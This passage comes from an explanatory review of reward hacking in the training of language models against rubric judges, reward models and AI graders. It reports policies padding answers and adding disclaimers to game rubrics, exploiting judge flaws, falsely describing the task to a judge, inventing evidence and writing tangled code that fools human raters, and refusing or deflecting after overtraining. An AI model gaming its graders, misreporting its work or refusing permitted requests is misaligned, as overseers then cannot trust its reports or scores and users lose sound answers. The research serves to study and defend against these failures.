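A stronger judge didn't make the rubric a good measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

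In the panel's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

However, the panel still had written criteria when it judged without the rubric. The judges were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to put a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. These instructions are sensible, but they favor the qualities the trained policy had lost. A panel with different instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

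The content of the rubrics probably explains the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% was for things to avoid, such as errors. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might be wrong, misleading or bloated. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria put somewhat more of the weight, 22.5%, on things to avoid.

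Training moved the policy toward the criteria that the rubric weighted more heavily. The share of "include" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add a sentence about consulting a doctor to any answer, even when the question doesn't call for one.

Another of the paper's results suggests why padding raises the reward. When the researchers put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, its answers earned about 75% of the medical reward under the panel's strict count. Without the rubric they earned about 25%, and training with the weak judge never raised this above 38%. The model could evidently cover most of the points in the rubrics, but it couldn't tell which points were listed without seeing them. A policy that can't see the list may therefore score higher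 by mentioning everything that might be on it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline and attributes much of it to the scoring formula rather than to missing criteria. Training a small Qwen model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

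When the reward is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the criterion that matters most by meeting easy ones. The researchers showed this before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. They then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. Training with the groups recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none.

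The weights and the formula are part of the written standard, just like the criteria, so this is also criteria error. But the judges contributed to the problem too. After training, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted answers on nearly half of the physicians' criteria where an independent judge rejected them, up from about a quarter before training.

The decline wasn't universal. Without a rubric, both of the study's judges preferred the trained model in creative writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a single model's opinion of "overall quality" is an unreliable reference for some subjects.

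### Which flaws a policy finds first

The researchers who planted biases in a rubric judge for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also recorded when policies began to exploit each one. One judge applies the rubric as usual. A second checks for a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer within the answer itself, and adds a bonus if it finds it:

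biased score = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy trains on the biased score. The researchers date the start of exploitation to the step at which the two scores have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

In the six runs where the policy exploited the planted bias, it started at very different times.

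| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical conversations | A tone of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical conversations | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

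The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is about 2.3. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Self-praise had ratios of just over 0.5, so it appeared more often in poor answers.

On each task, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. The researchers suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good work, training reinforces it along with the work, so the policy soon produces it often enough to benefit from the bonus. Training didn't reinforce self-praise this way, because answers that contained it usually scored badly on the rubric. Six runs with one small model can't establish a general rule, although the same ordering held when the researchers made the bonus smaller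 or larger.

A model can find a bias without being able to exploit it fully. When directly asked to, the model produced the favored words, tone and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. After exploitation began, the format also spread much more slowly than the other features.

The exploits hurt the model's performance. Training with the ordinary judge raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

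A planted bias differs from a natural one in ways that limit these results. The bonus is the same size for every answer and depends on a single feature that the researchers know how to detect. A natural bias may apply only to some subjects, vary in strength, or combine with other biases. The ordinary judge also has natural biases, which the experiment treats as part of the correct score. Because the researchers chose the planted biases, the results don't show which biases real judges have or how common they are.

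*Which Loopholes Get Found?* starts with flaws that real judges already have. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as an answer to a mathematics problem, even when they are given the correct solution to compare it with. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 such strings and how often the policy produced them, then multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure. If 2% of the policy's answers are "{" and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 answers will reward "{" about three times.

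Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first string to become common was the one with the highest exposure. In six of those runs, the judge accepted a different string more readily. A developer who tests only the judge can therefore miss the flaw that the policy will learn to exploit, because that also depends on what the policy tends to write.

The policies tended to write these strings only because the researchers had inserted them into earlier training examples. The original model had produced such answers 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, and a policy that had not seen the inserted strings never exploited its judge. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a trick the judge accepts is often the only answer in its group to get a reward. These judges worked from reference solutions instead of rubrics, but training should amplify such tricks in the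 same way with any judge that accepts something it shouldn't.

### Constitutions and boilerplate

A constitution has fewer details to exploit than a rubric, but its general principles leave more for the judge to interpret. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reports that overtrained models could reply too harshly to harmful requests. They could also add the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of these replies.

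*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a follow-up paper, gives an example of overtraining on a single broad principle about the good of humanity. The model was asked to choose between immortality and limitless power. At first it chose immortality and explained why. After 100 steps of training it made the same choice in one sentence. After 250 steps it declined to answer, recommended doctors, lawyers and counselors, and offered mental health resources.

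As with OpenAI's goblins, a judge comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one with a kind sentence or a referral, and this becomes a fault only when every answer includes one. No principle about a single answer forbids that repetition, so the fault would be a criteria error. But the 2022 method trains the policy against a reward model fitted to the judge's verdicts, so the reward model could also have exaggerated the judge's preference.

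Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreactive and accusatory replies, and the model's behavior seemed to improve. This suggests that the original wording caused at least some of the harshness, but the evidence is weak because a clearer principle can also correct a judge that was misreading the old one.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules, which required it to be honest, avoid harm, never game an evaluation, and prefer certain cheeses and American companies. The model first learned from documents about the constitution and from example answers. In the last stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the model's answers against the constitution and supplied the reward.

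The model learned the stated preferences almost perfectly, nearly always choosing the listed cheese and the American company, which it had rarely done before. But on MASK, a test of whether models lie, its lying rate fell after training on the documents and examples, then returned almost to its original level after training with the judge. In simulated office scenarios that tempt a model to cause harm, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

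We might expect this if the judge rewards answers that look consistent with the constitution. Anyone can see which cheese an answer recommends, but spotting a lie requires knowing how the model would otherwise have answered. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test that explanation, though. The last stage also included mathematics, coding and ordinary chat, and any of these could have undone the earlier progress.

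### How well the repairs work

Using a stronger judge is the obvious repair for grader error, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that it also reduces the damage overall. By one panel member's ratings, it cut the medical policy's decline in overall quality from 2.3 points to 1.0, and the science policy's from 1.7 to 0.3. But the strong judge also applies an incomplete rubric more faithfully, and both policies still ended up worse than the original model. (Asking a judge to reason before it scores is a separate measure that affects which exploits spread between judges.)

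In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed which criteria counted during training, without changing the judge or the criteria themselves. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric, using the same selection for every answer to a given prompt. On average this doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it makes the reward less steady for an answer that depends on a single criterion.

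For example, suppose answer A leads the average by 6 points on one criterion, and answer B leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of counting, both lead by 3 points on average. But A's lead is either 0 or 6, so its standard deviation is 3, while B's is only about 1.2. The signal for a trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore noisier than the signal for a broad improvement.

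The researchers trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger reference judge. In ordinary rubric training, the reference score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropping half of the criteria left the peak about the same but made the later decline smaller. Late in training, the average reference score in medicine was 30.1% with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 28.2% in ordinary training. In science it was 57.4% compared with 50.4%, though the score with half dropped had still fallen more than 16 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

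Dropout can't add criteria that a rubric lacks, since any selection from an incomplete list is also incomplete. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gaps before training starts. In their example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that says Paris is the capital but puts it in Asia gets full marks.

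Their method has one language model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. A second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, and a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, grading with the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the originals. The number of criteria barely grew, so most of the gain came from better criteria instead of longer lists. When the first model described possible flaws instead of writing an answer, accuracy rose only to 71.7%.

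The repaired rubrics were also better for training. A small Qwen model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with the originals. However, the method can fix only flaws that its attacking model finds and its checking model detects. A rubric that requires an answer to place Paris in Europe will still accept a false claim about the city's population.

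Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, avoid having to list every possible mistake. They point out that an ordinary rubric measures recall, meaning how much of the desired content is present. They add precision, which is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combine the two in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, this is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

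where P is precision and R is recall. Suppose that 5 of the 12 sentences in the padded answer about the seasons are necessary and correct. It covers every topic, so R is 1, P is 5/12, and F is about 0.59. The single sentence of the short answer earns half of the 18 points for things to include, so R is 0.5, P is 1, and F is about 0.67. The short answer now wins.

In medicine, policies trained with the ordinary rubric reward beat the original model in only 10.6% of comparisons. When the reward also included precision, they won 68.0%, and their answers were less than half as long. The judges for this result were given the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, which favor short, accurate answers, but the policies also beat the original model under other instructions.

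### How often the criteria themselves reward a bad answer

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) came closer than the training studies to measuring criteria error by itself. They collected 169 tasks in which the question calls for a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. For each task they wrote a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim. A language model then wrote a rubric from the question and the evidence, without seeing the certificate. Another model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge applied the rubric literally to this answer and an honest one. The rubric failed if the answer designed to score high violated the certificate but still scored at least as high as the honest one.

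One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials, so it gave no basis for a number. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the grading scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

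Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed least often, on 8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's failed most often, on 26%. On a harder subset of 45 tasks, Claude Opus 5's rubrics failed on 36%, while rubrics based on the certificates never failed, so the tasks were gradable and the models had written poor criteria for them. When Claude Opus 5 was told to reward faithfulness to the evidence, its failure rate was 22% instead of 36%, but the difference could be due to chance.

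A rubric's quality also depends on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, and for 27 of them, some rubrics failed and others didn't. So developers have reason to write several rubrics and test them before choosing one.

The exact rates are uncertain because another language model decides whether an answer violates the certificate. When Qin and colleagues had three models check the same 45 attacking answers, with rubrics and scores unchanged, the measured failure rates were 33%, 67% and 76%. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often rubrics fail on ordinary questions.

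### Does an omission game the authors, the text or the judge?

The answer that puts Paris in Asia would get full marks from any judge that applied the rubric correctly, as would the haiku made only of nature words, without anyone believing anything false about the answer. Adding a criterion stops this exploit, but using a better judge doesn't, because the exploit games the text of the rubric.

An exploit of a written rubric works on its text, even if the people who wrote it falsely believed their list was good enough. Their poor foresight explains why the gap exists, but a programmer who writes too few tests makes the same mistake. If misplaced confidence in a standard counted as gaming human beliefs, every exploit of a test program would count too, and the distinction between gaming people and gaming a program would no longer be useful.

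The ivermectin rubric is more like the one that rewards a nonexistent tax deduction, because it contains a false inference. If a physician had written that criterion, exploiting it would mean exploiting the physician's mistake. But a language model made the mistake, so the exploit involves a human belief only if a person reviewed the rubric and agreed with it.

Whether a failure comes from the rubric's text or from the judge also depends on how much freedom the judge has. A judge that must check each criterion separately can't mark an answer down for padding that no criterion mentions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that having the judge score the whole checklist at once, without changing any criterion, recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria.

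A general criterion such as "makes no false claims" gives the judge similar freedom. It closes many gaps in the written criteria, but the judge must then find the false claims itself. If it misses one, the mistake is a grader error rather than a criteria error. Ryu and colleagues had this problem with their precision score. The models they considered as training judges agreed fairly well with stronger models about which sentences were true, but only moderately about which were necessary.

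## Does an exploit of one AI grader work on other AI graders?

If several graders reward the same quirk, it probably has a shared cause. The raters' choices may have taught it to all of them, but the graders may also have picked it up from similar text before they were trained on any choices, or it may be a habit of language models in general.

### Twenty-five reward models from one set of labels

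Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much chance matters by training 25 reward models on the same data. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in a random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of web text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again varying only the seed. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and factually accurate summaries of news articles.

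The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models diverged once the researchers optimized against them. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others built on the same pretrained copy scored that pick lower than it did, and those built on a different copy scored it lower still. Two reward models built on different copies disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Larger reward models showed the same gap. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the reward models also increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

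Much of the reward a policy gains from a single reward model therefore comes from quirks of that network. Some of these quirks arise in pretraining, before the network has learned from any human choices, so reward models built from the same pretrained model share them.

### Why different pretraining helps

If different networks make different accidental errors, averaging their scores should cancel out some of those errors. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the networks' scores comparable. They added a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

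A standard formula shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each of k reward models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the errors of five reward models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, averaging their scores removes only 32% of the error variance. With ρ = 0.3, it removes 56%. Adding more reward models reduces only the part of the error they don't share. Different pretraining seeds help because they lower ρ.

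The results followed this pattern. The researchers picked the best of several Reddit summaries and compared it with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3% with five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that also differed in pretraining. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason for such gains. It proves that a policy's improvement on the proxy reward carries over to the gold reward if the two are close enough, and derives how quickly averaging over training runs brings the proxy closer.

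A larger T5 model trained on the same human comparisons decided those wins. The researchers therefore also graded with PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those comparisons, and found more overoptimization. Some exploits apparently worked on the grader trained on the same comparisons but not on PaLM 2.

### Faults that every ensemble shared

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that averaging did not prevent, even with different pretraining seeds.

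| Task | What changed during training | What the training data favored |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list form rose to about 50% | Nothing obvious: about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the amount of copied text | Slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and dropped numbers | Claims that follow from the article |

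These habits probably have different causes. Raters slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, so every reward model could have learned that preference from them, and optimization would have magnified it. Leaving numbers out of news summaries is closer to criteria error. A summary without numbers can't get a number wrong, so even a perfect fact-checker would reward the omission if accuracy were the only criterion.

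It is harder to blame people for the lists, because raters had chosen them about as often as they had rejected them. The rounded figures could hide a slight preference, which optimization might have amplified. Three of the five reward models in the ensemble produced policies that wrote lists about half the time, and so did their average. A developer who found the same fault in three separately pretrained networks might well have blamed the raters.

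Reward models can therefore share a fault that people don't have. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can agree on a wrong judgment about cases far from their training data. For example, if raters usually preferred the longer of two answers, all five models in an ensemble may keep favoring longer answers, even at lengths no rater judged.

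### Judges that learned another judge's reasoning

The reward models in that experiment shared a design, a source of pretraining text and a set of labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that worked on graders with much less in common.

Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some output a score directly. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then to predict its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three small policies against these judges and had the gold judge score the policies' answers.

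With the judges that scored directly, the policies overoptimized in the ordinary way. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly full marks from their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Judged by the gold score alone, the training was a clear success.

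The researchers inspected 100 answers from a policy they had trained from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found the same strategy throughout. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead gave the judge a false account of the task and of how well the policy had done it.

The training judge's agreement with the gold judge didn't predict which exploits would carry over. In the table below, 100 means perfect agreement on ordinary answers and 0 means chance-level agreement.

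| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, scores directly with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons, trained on the gold judge's scores only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons, trained on its reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, trained on its reasoning and scores | 89.3 | Kept rising |

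The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led the policy to an exploit that also worked on the gold judge. Judges trained on very short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, led to more ordinary overoptimization than those trained on longer reasoning.

This may explain an apparent conflict with the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, where judges that reasoned usually led to lower peaks than judges that gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues' judges had learned from the gold model's verdicts without its reasoning. Imitating the reasoning seems to have made Liu and colleagues' judges better copies of the gold judge, including its weaknesses. These judges fit the view that a reward model is a stored copy of a judgment, but the judgment they copied came from another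 language model.

The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark where a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares an answer with one from a baseline model. Its prompts also differed from the training prompts, and training used scores instead of comparisons. The Llama policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the models listed, only OpenAI's much more capable o3 did better, at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored 39.1%.

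A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the technical ones. Its answers also misrepresented what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept the false version.

No human raters scored any of these answers. The evidence that the answers are bad comes from the researchers' own reading, which is persuasive when an answer plainly ignores the request but doesn't measure how often people would be fooled.

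### Is this a third kind of failure?

This exploit is the strongest candidate so far for a failure that is neither human nor specific to one program. It worked on judges of different sizes and with different instructions, so it isn't a quirk of a single network. The judges' input included the user's real request, so they weren't missing a fact, as the rater of the tax answer was. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's reasoning repeats the answer's false account of the task without checking it against that request.

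A person would probably not make this mistake, because someone who asks for a story and gets an argument that the reply deserves full marks can see that the story is missing.

More specific instructions didn't help either. The gold judge's prompt already included an instruction to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the prompt to describe this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

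An exploit that works on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 may not work on other companies' models, because OpenAI made both and they may share training data or methods. The benchmark allows Gemini 2.5 as an alternative judge, but the reported results use only GPT-4.1. Policies that started from two Qwen models also scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy. It is unclear how much of the effect depends on the answers' meaning. The judges' reasoning suggests that they accepted what the answers said, but nobody paraphrased the answers to check whether they would still score well.

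An exploit that works on many AI judges still relies on grader error, just as a flaw in a widely used library is still a software flaw when it affects thousands of programs. Each judge misapplied its instructions, and the whole gap between its score and the correct one is grader error. But the usual remedies for a flaw in one grader may not work here. Retraining the judge or averaging its scores with those of other judges removes errors that vary from one network to the next. If the same persuasive text causes the same mistake in most language models, those remedies leave it in place.

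### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are more likely to share such weaknesses if their errors are similar in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

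Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models share a wrong answer, because models pick some wrong answers more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how strongly other models' wrong answers to each question clustered on the same one. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this stricter baseline predicted. The excess was modest, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

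Those studies tested models on answering questions, while *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model's verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label.

Kohli converts the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

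n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the reciprocal of the earlier formula for averaging. If k judges have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of n_eff independent judges. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Panels of people, simulated by drawing labels from the same hundred annotators, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

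All nine judges got the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs wrong. In about half of these mistakes, they labeled the pair a contradiction when most people didn't, even though people labeled only 16.5% of all the pairs as contradictions. This is direct evidence that AI graders can share a fault that human graders don't have.

Some pairs are ambiguous, and a narrow majority of annotators may be wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 votes.

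Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. This is consistent with how exploits spread between the reasoning judges, though Kohli's judges graded fixed sentences that nobody had optimized.

### Using one model to check another

An AI company that has another company's model check its own model's answers can't assume that the two will make different mistakes. The most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel came from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o with Claude. Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The three-model panel in the rubric study would also have missed any mistake that all three models shared.

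Majority votes are less accurate for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes doesn't show which model is right.

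Shared mistakes also distort the scores an AI judge gives to other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The largest Qwen2.5 model, one of the judges, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

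The researchers measured similarity with a formula that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models are by comparing their agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI checkers will be least independent when people find it hardest to check the work themselves. These findings are correlations, and the researchers point out that proving cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

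A company can look for checkers whose mistakes differ. Tieman and Markou found that differences in the meaning of two models' answers didn't help predict which pairs would fail independently, but a measure based on file compression did better. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of wording and order. Even the pairs with the least in common by this measure shared more mistakes than chance would predict, though their excess of 0.086 was about half the 0.167 of pairs with the most in common.

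Training makes the problem harder because it can push a policy toward answers that every judge overrates, even if such answers are rare in ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school math problems, rewarding each answer with the average verdict of four models from different developers. The policy's accuracy improved at first but fell with further training, while the average verdict kept rising.

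The experiment averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the four models gave to "Yes, this is correct", so a very low probability from one model greatly reduces the reward. If three models give 90% and the fourth gives 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. The rising reward therefore suggests that most of the models were giving high probabilities to the policy's wrong answers, although the average alone doesn't show which ones.

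*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested a stricter rule, which accepts an answer only if judges from three model families all accept it. After a policy had trained against an AI judge, this panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two reduced the rate by only 2 percentage points. If the judges' errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47%, so correlation accounts for only 8 of the 55 points. The panel failed mostly because each judge was easy to fool, since the two more lenient ones must have accepted roughly nine in ten wrong answers.

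The choice of judge can matter more than the number of judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained the same half-billion-parameter policy on math problems against different judges, none of which had access to the correct answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47% of the policy's wrong solutions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 76%, and OLMo-2-7B accepted 89%, though the three judges are about the same size. The wrong solutions they accepted were typically fluent and easy to follow. In one, from a somewhat larger policy, every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

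## Does an exploit of an AI grader also fool people?

A hurried person might also accept a fluent solution with one arithmetic mistake near the end. Researchers can test this by showing people the answers that a policy has learned to write for its grader and counting how many wrong ones they accept. Few have done so, because it takes many hours of paid work. The best-known attempt, by Wen and colleagues, uses three scores to separate grader error from label error.

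### How many wrong answers people accepted

The researchers chose two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the policy had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program to pass all of a problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies, one against a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other against a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model. But a pilot study had found that raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

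For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers the model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

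| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the first and last as percentages, but the relative increases were about 59% and 62%.) These shares cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so they don't depend on a change in its accuracy, which barely improved. After training with the task-specific reward model, people's verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

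Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy was trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. The programmers also put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and writing slightly more tests.

The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, a policy might defend one answer at first and the other by the end, which revealed the error. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters found it harder to follow and relied more on tests. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test that the rater wrote. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the rater quickly spotted the error.

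The programming policy's reward came from a test program, without any human ratings. The test program had no beliefs to exploit, but the exploit also worked on people because they checked code in much the same way. The test program's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, while true correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49. Human judgment did affect the reward through the choice of tests, which the researchers had designed to imitate the raters. Even so, whether an exploit carries over to people seems to depend less on the type of grader than on whether people rely on the same evidence as the grader.

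The researchers also trained policies on true correctness. With these policies, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect rewards had caused most of the increase. In the reading task, this was partly because the arguments stayed unconvincing, so raters often chose "not sure", which didn't count as acceptance.

### The story that the reward model never saw

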